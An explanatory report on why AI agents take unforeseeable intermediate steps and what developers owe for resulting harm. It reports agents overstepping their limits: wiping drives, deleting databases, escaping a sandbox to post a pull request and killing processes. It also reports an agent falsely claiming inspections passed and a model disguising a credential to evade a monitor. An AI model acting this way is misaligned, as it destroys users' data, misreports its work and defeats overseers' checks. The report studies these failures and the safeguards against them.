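# Unforeseeable intermediate actions of AI agents and the responsibility of their developers

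## What intermediate actions are and what it means to foresee them

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) running in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses its own steps towards it. Each step between receiving the goal and delivering the result is an intermediate action, and the sequence of actions and observations in one run is a trajectory. Developers usually cannot say in advance which steps an agent will take, and some of those steps have wiped drives and leaked passwords. This raises the question, for both lawyers and engineers, of what a developer owes to people harmed by a step that nobody predicted.

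### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Another program turns some of that text into action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The harness sends the model the goal and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness executes the call, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and sends the result back to the model, which produces either another call or a final answer. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

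Each result becomes part of what the model reads next, so an early observation, such as an error message or a folder name, can change everything the agent does afterward. The same agent can also act differently each time it attempts the same task, which is called non-determinism. This happens partly because models normally pick each word at random, with more probable words picked more often.

An ordinary clean-up script, unlike an agent, follows fixed rules. It might delete any file in the temporary folder that nobody has opened for thirty days. A reviewer can read that rule and state what the script is able to delete before it ever runs. If the rule contains a mistake, anyone can find it by reading the text. *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the word "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow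 "predefined code paths". It recommends agents for open-ended problems, where a programmer cannot write a fixed path or even predict the number of steps. The unpredictability of agents therefore follows from their purpose, since a workflow would do the job more predictably if the steps were known.

A developer could still write down the permitted actions, but only in part. Zhong and colleagues compared six widely used harnesses and found that three of them ship with a hundred or more rules about which typed commands may run. These rules match the wording of a command, but differently worded commands can have the same effect. For example, a rule against the standard deletion command does not stop a one-line Python program that deletes the same file. A sandbox is a firmer barrier because it restricts the files a command can reach, but an agent that is supposed to clean up a disk needs access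 to that disk.

### An invented task: freeing disk space

Suppose that an accounting firm keeps its clients' documents on a server with 1,000 gigabytes of storage, 960 of them in use. An employee tells an agent to free up disk space and get usage below 70 per cent. The run might go like this:

1. The agent runs a command that reports disk usage: 96 per cent.
2. It lists the largest folders. Among them are a software cache of 25 gigabytes, 40 gigabytes of logs and a folder called "old_exports" with 310 gigabytes in it.
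3. It empties the cache, which the software can rebuild. Usage falls to 935 gigabytes.
4. It compresses the logs and saves another 30. Usage is still above 90 per cent.
5. It checks when anyone last changed a file in "old_exports". The answer is fourteen months ago.
6. It deletes "old_exports".
7. It checks usage again, finds 59.5 per cent, and tells the employee that it freed 365 gigabytes by clearing caches, logs and unused exports.

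The folder held the only copies of receipts that clients had handed in for earlier tax years. The employee had neither asked the agent to delete client documents nor forbidden it. None of the first five steps looks alarming, and the fifth even looks diligent. An employee who reads only the closing message would conclude that the job is finished.

For that reason, some testers now examine the whole trajectory. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated agent that handles building permits. The agent looks up the source records and learns that a fire-safety inspection is awaiting a repeat visit. Two turns later, it moves the permit to final closeout and states that all inspections passed. An automated "attacker" playing an impatient user pushes for that outcome, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

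Agents have taken actions like step six in practice. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, a user reported that Google's coding tool Antigravity erased his entire D: drive while clearing a project cache. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and 158 of them involved confirmed harm. In 50 of the 290, the model had understood the task but then expanded its scope. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code.

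Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, point out that users describe the state they want but seldom define which intermediate behaviour is acceptable. Listing every constraint would be infeasible and would defeat the point of giving instructions in plain language. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, retells a press report about a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the outreach, but it had presumably not occurred to him to rule out a sponsorship.

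Jones and colleagues study only harmful steps that an agent takes deliberately after misreading what the user wanted, and leave out slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save. That limit suits research on how well agents infer intentions. In this report, "intermediate action" covers both, because the client whose receipts are gone has no reason to care about the difference.

### Developer, deployer and user

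The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer, which in the example is the accounting firm, puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The user is the employee who typed the request. The clients who lost their receipts had none of these roles and no say in how the agent was built, deployed or used.

In practice more companies are involved. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relays the founder's account, Anthropic had made the underlying model and Cursor the agent, and the deletion took a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Rental companies then could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment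 after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test environment, ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it unasked. It used an access token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

Two companies count as developers here, and the loss also depended on choices about tokens and backups that neither a model's training nor its tests could settle. Blame can fall on people far removed from the model's development. When an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season, the channel that had commissioned the show investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Even when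 a developer is responsible, therefore, it is seldom the only responsible party.

### Foreseeing the step, the rate or the kind of harm

"Nobody could have foreseen this" can mean several things, and the disk-space task helps to pull them apart.

Foreseeing the step means predicting one particular action. Before the accounting firm installed anything, the developer would have had to know that the sixth action in this run would delete "old_exports". The developer had never seen the server and did not know that the folder existed. Even a trial run on a perfect copy of the server would not have shown for certain what the agent would do, because in that run it might have stopped after step five and asked. The deployer knew what was in the folder but not what the agent would do. Yao makes the general point that a user cannot predict how an agent will carry out a loosely worded instruction, and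 that the developer may not have foreseen it either.

Foreseeing the rate means predicting how often a type of action occurs over many runs. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one clean-up run in 10,000 deletes data the user wanted to keep. A developer whose customers start 50,000 such runs a day should then expect about five of these deletions daily, though it cannot predict which servers will be affected. It also matters whether the rate is per run or per action. If the chance were one in 10,000 per action, and independent from one action to the next, a session of 300 actions would have about a 3 per cent chance of at least one such deletion.

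Developers make forecasts of this sort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with that model family, describes one. OpenAI had the new model continue recorded coding work from inside the company, starting at various points, and used an automated monitor to grade the severity of its actions. Level 3 on the scale is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, at rates that OpenAI described as low in absolute terms. OpenAI was therefore forecasting the frequency of actions that it had defined partly by the user's failure to expect them. In an example from its internal monitoring that is close to step six, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, but the agent could not find them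 under the names given and ran its destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI cautions that results from its own staff's usage do not directly measure safety elsewhere, because outside customers use the model differently.

Foreseeing the kind of harm requires much less. A developer only has to see that an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) warned that simple instructions like "clean the folder" can mask commands that lead to data loss. OpenAI had also trained the model against one form of the problem and built a test for it, both dealing mainly with whether the agent preserves changes that a user makes while it is working. That is much narrower than the warning, and an agent could do well on the test and still delete "old_exports".

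The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered are also strong evidence about the kind of harm but almost none about its rate, since nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A developer has to name a type of action before counting how often it happens, so rates are available only for harms that somebody has already thought of. The kind of harm can be described broadly ("loss of data") or in detail ("loss of tax receipts because an agent took a folder's name and age as signs that nobody needed it"), and lawyers disagree about which description should count.

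### Where foresight enters the law

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to someone to whom care was owed. A claimant has to establish four elements:

- Duty: the developer owed some care to the accounting firm's clients, people with whom it had no dealings.
- Breach: it did less than a reasonable developer would have done, for instance by letting the agent delete files permanently without asking for confirmation.
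- Causation: with that precaution in place, the receipts would have survived.
- Harm within the scope of liability: the clients suffered a loss, and the loss is closely enough connected to the careless conduct. American courts call this test of connection proximate cause.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) shows that US courts use foreseeability to decide duty, breach and proximate cause. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to emphasize the specific chain of events. If the court accepts that the agent's harmful behaviour was unforeseeable, the claim fails. Abungu confines his argument to personal injury, which the law has long treated with special concern. The accounting firm example illustrates how the elements fit together, but the firm's clients might well lose in court because lost receipts are a weaker basis for a claim than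 physical injury.

Discussions of alternatives to arguing over foresight use three further terms. Strict liability makes a defendant legally responsible for harm without proof of carelessness. A pre-deployment review is the set of tests and decisions that a developer completes, using its own staff or outsiders, before users get a model or agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

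Some precautions work without anyone predicting the intermediate step. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. This was a small trial of a research system. On the accounting firm's server, the same mechanism would have kept "old_exports" recoverable until the employee approved its deletion, without anyone having to guess that the agent would pick that folder, though an employee in a hurry might have approved the deletion anyway.

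Even if a developer could not have foreseen the deletion at step six, it may still be responsible, because it may have measured how often such deletions happen, or been able to, or named this kind of harm in its own documents. The remaining question is what courts, regulators and customers can still ask a developer to do when nobody could foresee the step.

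## Why the same task, run many times, takes different steps

An agent's steps are hard to foresee partly because they change when the agent repeats a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to change the part of Django, a toolkit for building websites, that splits long lists into pages. The model behind the agent, Qwen3-32B, wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) both times. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, and the second searched a whole directory. The first put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program, while the second completed the task.

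Both runs used the same model, instructions and files, and the researchers had turned off the random choice of tokens. Random choice is the best-known reason why agents vary, but evidently not the only one. The other reasons matter for responsibility because a developer can remove some of them with moderate effort but can hardly remove one of them.

### Random sampling

At each point in its output, a model assigns a score to every token that could come next. The program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a procedure known as sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If *zᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the token's probability is

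*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose the agent on the accounting firm's server has just listed the largest folders, and its next word will be "check", "ask" or "delete", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At zero, the program takes the highest-scoring token, so the agent should check the folder's age every time. (An action usually depends on many such draws, not one.) Lowering the temperature makes an unlikely step rarer, and a temperature of zero is supposed to rule it out.

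### Rounding at temperature zero

Rounding can make repeated runs of the same task differ. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, attributes changes in the order of a model's calculations between runs mainly to changes in the server's workload. For a fixed workload, the order is normally fixed too. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors inside a graphics chip, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but according to the company this is mostly wrong. A server groups requests from different customers into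 batches, and the most efficient way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. The rounding in one customer's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This changes the output only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but that has many chances to happen in a long answer.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then rewrote the affected calculations so that batch size no longer influenced them, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This test covered one prompt on one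 model, but removing the suspected cause eliminated all the variation, which is good evidence that the explanation is right.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips, like batching, change a model's responses even when the program always picks the most likely token. An agent could therefore behave differently after a move to new machines, even if nobody had changed the model.

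### Tool results that change

The model's input varies as well. A web search returns different pages from one week to the next, and a command that worked yesterday may time out today. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in tool results can lead an agent to take different steps even when the model chooses tokens deterministically.

The agent's actions also change its surroundings. A second run on the accounting firm's server would not repeat the first, because the first had already emptied the cache and deleted "old_exports". Researchers avoid this by resetting everything between runs or by using tools that don't change anything. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, used the second method, giving his agents a fixed collection of documents to search. A deployer can use these methods on a test copy of the server but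 not on the live one.

### Feedback

These differences spread because each output and tool result becomes part of the agent's later input. Bjarnason and colleagues write a trajectory as a chain of the instructions *C₁*, the model's first output *G₁*, the tool's response *R₁*, the second output *G₂*, and so on. The model reads *C₁*, *G₁* and *R₁* before producing *G₂*, so a change in *G₁* alters the input to every later step. It often alters *R₁* too, because a different command gets a different response.

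In the Django example, a change of wording came before a narrower search, which showed the agent less of the code. The two runs illustrate the mechanism but don't prove that the wording caused the failure, because they could have diverged at many later points and the first might have failed anyway.

Across the whole experiment, the median first difference between runs fell within the first 1 per cent of the trajectory. For one coding model, DeepSWE-preview, it came at the fifth token with the recommended temperature. Turning off sampling by setting the temperature to zero only delayed it to the 56th. Many of these first differences must be harmless, since "search" and "check" can lead to the same command. But differences in what agents do also tend to come early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which tested six models on tasks requiring several tool calls, found that 60 per cent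 of first divergences occurred in the first two steps.

### The arithmetic of long runs

An agent that nearly always does the same thing at each step will seldom do the same thing throughout a long task. If each step of a second run matches the first run with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, the chance that all *n* steps match is *pⁿ*. Over fifty steps, this chance is 0.36 when *p* = 0.98 and 0.08 when *p* = 0.95. Over 300 steps, it is about 0.002 even when *p* = 0.98.

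Independence is a crude assumption. It implies that a mismatch at step three doesn't change the chance of one at step four, but feedback makes a run that has left the reference path likely to stay off it. If mismatches cluster in a few runs, more runs will match from start to finish than if mismatches were independent. Without any assumption about how the steps are related, a matching rate of 0.98 at each of fifty steps is compatible with any chance between 0 and 0.98 that all fifty match.

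The calculation also assumes the same rate at every step. When Mehta compared pairs of runs by Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta, agreement fell from 0.38 at the first step to 0.13 at the third. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement was still 0.74 at the second step. The result also depends on how a match is defined, since two searches for the same fact in different words could count as the same step or different steps. The formula shows how quickly small variations accumulate, but it is unsuitable for forecasting how a particular agent will behave.

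### What repeated runs have shown

Mehta tested four models on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could only search, open a document or submit an answer, and they took about five steps per question. Each model attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all. Ten attempts at a question produced on average 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama. The tasks were short and the documents didn't change, so an agent with a full command line probably has much more room to vary.

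Models were less accurate on questions where their runs took many different paths. Accuracy was 82 to 87 per cent where ten runs produced one or two sequences, and 41 to 65 per cent where they produced four or more. Hard questions cause both varied paths and errors, which explains part of the gap, and for Claude the link disappeared once Mehta adjusted for difficulty. Disagreement between runs can still serve as a warning. When three of the models answered only questions on which three runs agreed, their accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87 or 88 per cent, but they left about four questions in ten unanswered.

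In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing and file handling and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times per model, with the temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They scored how consistently an agent succeeded or failed at a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. All the models scored low, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of solving a problem.

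Customers usually care whether an agent will succeed every time. Pass^k measures this as the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over a set of tasks. If an agent succeeds at one task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, its chance for that task is *pᵏ*. Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by counting combinations. If 8 of 10 runs succeeded, 56 of the 252 ways to pick five runs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^5 for that task is 22 per cent. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can throw away bad attempts and keep a good one. Pass^k is more informative for an agent that issues refunds or deletes files, because every attempt has consequences.

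An agent may solve many more tasks at least once in several attempts than it solves every time. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three coding models on 500 software repair tasks, using two harnesses and two temperature settings and running each configuration ten times. In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times. If every task had an independent 34.4 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the agent would be expected to solve only 0.5 per cent all five times. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others, and the average score does not show which.

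Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the errors themselves. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer thirty times has only bias, while one that jumps between several answers has a lot of variance. In one study, researchers sampled models from 2025 at least 30 times per question on multiple-choice tests, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

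Hard questions take longer, which might by itself explain that pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear.

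This inconsistency makes a few test runs a less reliable check. A tester is likely to notice a consistent fault the first time the task comes up, but an inconsistent one may not appear for several runs. However, the researchers measured the share of error due to variance, which can rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes overall. They did not establish why longer runs become less consistent. Their main tasks also had definite right answers, unlike "free up disk space".

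### Repeatable and predictable

A developer may be able to repeat a run that it could not have predicted. Computers use a starting value, called the seed, to generate the "random" numbers for sampling, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. A developer that fixes the seed, removes the effect of batching and feeds the agent recorded tool results can replay a run exactly. After an accident, investigators could replay the first five steps on the accounting firm's server, add an instruction to ask before deleting anything, and see whether the agent still deleted the folder.

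Even when the steps are repeatable, nobody knows them until the agent has taken them once. After its fix, Thinking Machines could predict the second answer about Feynman only because it had already seen the first. A model with a fixed seed is as mechanical as a clean-up script, but no reviewer can read its billions of numbers like a script's rule, so in practice the only way to find out what it will do is to run it.

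The run also has to use the real input, such as the accounting firm's folder names, which a developer testing in advance does not have. Even changes that preserve the input's meaning can have a large effect. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents five rewordings of each task, and the accuracy of several models dropped sharply on the general-assistant tasks.

An agent that takes the same steps on every run may also repeat the same mistakes. Mehta found that on 5.5 to 10 per cent of questions, depending on the model, the agent followed the same one or two paths almost every time and usually gave a wrong answer. Such an agent is easier to test, since the mistake will appear whenever a tester sets that question, but it is more dangerous if no tester ever sets it.

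### Different paths, stable rates

Despite this variation, a developer can still predict an agent's overall results across many tasks. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, the strongest of their coding models, through the 500 tasks ten times, its score stayed between 61.8 and 65.0 per cent. Across all the configurations, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though the trajectories diverged almost immediately. For Devstral-2, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.1 points. It would have been about 2.2 points if the agent had had the same chance of solving every task. It was lower because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

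Mehta found much the same when he varied the temperature on 20 questions, with five runs of each. Accuracy hardly moved, while the number of different paths generally grew:

| Model | Accuracy at temperature 0 | Accuracy at 0.7 | Different paths at 0 | Different paths at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 85% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 87% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
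| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 82% | 2.3 | 3.3 |

On this view, developers should be asked to foresee the rate rather than the individual step, because foreseeing the rate is possible and more useful. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that varied paths can be an advantage, since an agent that can reach its goal in several ways may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one that always follows the same plan.

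The argument holds for common outcomes over many tasks, but it has limits. A success rate of 63 per cent is easy to measure in ten runs, but a harmful deletion may occur only once in thousands. The rate also applies only to a particular configuration. DeepSWE-preview's score with one harness fell from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent when the researchers set the temperature to zero, so a deployer that changes a setting may invalidate the developer's figures. A single customer's results may also not match the average. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks in online business software, describes three runs of one model on the same task with very different outcomes. Variation was greatest on complex tasks that involved several applications.

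The steps an agent takes can cause harm whatever its final score. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were fairly consistent in the types of action they used but much less consistent in their order. On the accounting firm's server, copying a folder and then deleting it is safe, but if the agent deletes it first, there is nothing left to copy.

### What a developer can remove, and at what cost

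Sampling is the easiest source of variation to turn off, where the provider allows it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Where users can set it, the temperature may not have the expected effect. Mehta found that Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in more than 99 per cent of runs at a temperature of 0.7, until he changed a second setting. Turning sampling off can also lower performance, depending on the model. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 percentage points at temperature zero, but Devstral-2 scored 63.8 per cent at zero and 63.5 per cent at its recommended temperature, a difference well within the noise.

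Removing the effect of batching makes the server slower. In a test by Thinking Machines, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. The company had not put much work into speed, so engineers can probably reduce the remaining 60 per cent slowdown. Only whoever runs the server can make this change. An accounting firm that buys access to a model over the internet has to take what the provider offers, as does a company that builds agents on another company's model.

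Developers can freeze tool results during testing by recording them or by using a copy of the system. This makes comparisons between versions fairer, but it doesn't help in live use, where the agent has to respond to current conditions.

Clearer instructions are an easier way to make an agent's steps more consistent. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* reports that ambiguity in the task affected consistency more than the choice of model. A developer can train an agent to ask when a request is unclear, and a deployer can teach its staff to write better requests. The employee at the accounting firm could have limited the agent to caches and logs. Instructions cannot cover every case, however, as Jones and colleagues argue in discussing the limits that users leave unstated.

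Another option is to average over many attempts. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers to the same question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They consider this impractical for agents acting in the world, because the starting state usually can't be restored. For example, an agent freeing disk space can draft and compare 32 plans, but once it deletes "old_exports", it may be unable to undo the deletion and try another plan.

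A developer cannot remove feedback as a source of variation. An agent that ignored tool results would not have noticed that the disk was still over 90 per cent full after it had compressed the logs, and it would be no better than a script. A developer can limit how far an early divergence spreads, for example by saving checkpoints to which the agent can return, as *SaaS-Bench* suggests. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* recommends comparing the first one or two tool calls with those of a reference run, which would catch most divergences early. That check would probably have found nothing wrong on the accounting firm's server, because the agent began by measuring disk usage and listing folders and did not delete anything until step six. Any agent worth using is therefore somewhat unpredictable, and whether a developer that sells one has chosen that unpredictability is a question for negligence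 law.

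## The failures that OpenAI's pre-release tests missed in a long-running model

A developer that cannot predict an agent's steps can still test the agent before release and fix the problems it finds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company's tests missed several kinds of unwanted behaviour in an unreleased general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. During limited use inside the company, the model got past restrictions on its own access, and OpenAI suspended that use until it had built new safeguards.

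OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so it recommends staged release, which it calls iterative deployment. A developer first gives the model to a few users, watches it closely, and widens access only after dealing with whatever goes wrong. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the model's steps. But it assumes that the early surprises will be small, or at least that they will harm only people who agreed to take part.

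### The pull request

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version in which entrants compete to reach a target score in the fewest training steps and may change only the training method and its settings. They submit their results as pull requests, which are public proposals to add code to a project on GitHub.

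OpenAI gave its model this task in an internal evaluation and told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step. But it followed the contest's instructions for entrants, which were to open a pull request. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a way round the restrictions and opened pull request 287.

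Earlier models had given up on the pull request. OpenAI says this was because they were less persistent and didn't find a weakness in the sandbox, which suggests that they had also tried to publish. If so, they would have passed a test that recorded only whether a model got out of the sandbox. Counting their failed attempts would have shown that a more persistent model might succeed. OpenAI doesn't say whether it knew about these attempts before the incident.

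Nobody could fairly have expected OpenAI to predict pull request 287, but the company had foreseen this kind of failure. More than a year earlier, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had listed "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards" among the capabilities that could pose risks of severe harm, and OpenAI was still developing tests for them. It had no good way to measure how often such failures happened in long sessions, and a test that ended after half an hour would have shown this model failing to get out.

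Persistence is also something customers want. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two agents work on the same contest for about two weeks, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. In its view, the biggest failing was that the Claude agent kept stopping to ask for directions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in its first run. Training a model out of this habit makes it more useful for long tasks but, judging by OpenAI's experience, may also make it more likely to keep trying to get past an obstacle that should have stopped it.

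### Judging the whole sequence

Many safety controls examine one action at a time and either allow it, block it or ask the user to approve it. OpenAI found that this was no longer enough for a model that might act for hours, days or even weeks, because checking each action separately cannot show what the actions are for together. A reviewer also has to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

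In OpenAI's example, the company asked the model to solve a problem, and the model discovered that other systems had submitted successful solutions. These were private, but the model tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. An automated scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the credential to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI says that each step in a run like this can look acceptable on its own, even though nobody would have approved the result.

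The same difficulty arises with the accounting firm's server, although the agent there evaded nothing. A check on single actions would have shown only that an agent with permission to delete files was deleting a folder. A reviewer with the whole trajectory could have noticed that the agent looked up the folder's age but never opened a file in it or searched for a second copy.

OpenAI's example is less clear-cut than the lesson drawn from it, because trying to obtain other entrants' private solutions was objectionable from the start, and the model stated openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner. Anyone reading along would have stopped it. The scanner missed the evasion because it looked only for a credential in a recognisable form. The example is good evidence for reading the whole trajectory, but little evidence of how well that would work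 on a model that did not explain itself.

The same doubt applies to the pull request, which was public and bound to attract notice. The blogger thezvi observes in *openai shares some alignment problems* that when models have got out of their sandboxes, it has mostly been to report a finished task. Early use can reveal failures that tests miss, but if models also got out for other reasons, the developer might never hear of it.

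### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It reasoned that tests are most useful when their sessions resemble real ones in content and length, and incidents provide examples of both. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. It gives no figures, and it changed several things at once, so the size of the effect is unclear.

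OpenAI had found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, so it next trained them to retain instructions better, which kept the model within its instructions for longer. thezvi doubts that forgetting was the real problem. He thinks the model's drive to finish the task was overriding its instructions and the user's evident wishes. The speedrun gives his view some support. Poor memory might explain why a model overlooked an instruction about Slack, but it less easily explains an hour of searching for a way out.

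OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This leaves the decision with someone who wants the task finished and may not be the person at risk. By August, OpenAI was sending the most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams instead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

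OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model's commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and never took effect. Whether this case is minor depends on whether one grades the outcome or the attempt. A developer that wants to forecast harm should grade the attempt, because a similar command may take effect next time.

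According to a footnote in the report, a rerun will not necessarily reproduce the misbehaviour, because models vary from run to run and OpenAI could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model misbehaved in one out of every three attempts at a task. Four clean reruns in a row would occur about 20 per cent of the time even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Rerunning each task many times, with and without the new safeguards, would give a fairer comparison.

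Another method is to feed the monitor a recording of the original run. OpenAI later did this with its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Because the recorded steps never change, this method shows whether the monitor would have raised the alarm but not what the agent would have done after an interruption.

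After these checks, OpenAI restored limited internal access. By the time of the report, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately set the monitor to err on the side of caution at first, and was now adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

### Who bears the cost of discovery

OpenAI is right that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Limited use exposed the model to real working conditions that the tests lacked, and OpenAI acted on what it learned, although this hindered its own research somewhat. Even thezvi, who criticises the model harshly, praises the company for taking it offline and describing the failures candidly.

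Tests cannot catch everything, but that doesn't excuse missing a failure that a reasonable test would have caught. A long task whose files contradict the user's instructions is an ordinary situation, because programmers routinely give agents projects that contain instructions written by someone else.

The discovery also reached people outside OpenAI. The company quickly closed the pull request, but contestants had already read it. OpenAI lists six successive record submissions that cite it, with step counts falling from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Prime Intellect's Claude agent. The contestants gained a useful technique from the incident, so it would be odd to call them victims.

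The speedrun may have become a less reliable way to compare AI agents with humans. In April, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, described it as a way to compare agents' contributions with human progress. In May, Prime Intellect reported that its Claude agent had reached 2,930 steps, beating a "human baseline" of 2,990. OpenAI's list includes a 2,990-step record that cites pull request 287. If this is the same record, an unreleased AI model contributed to the human baseline.

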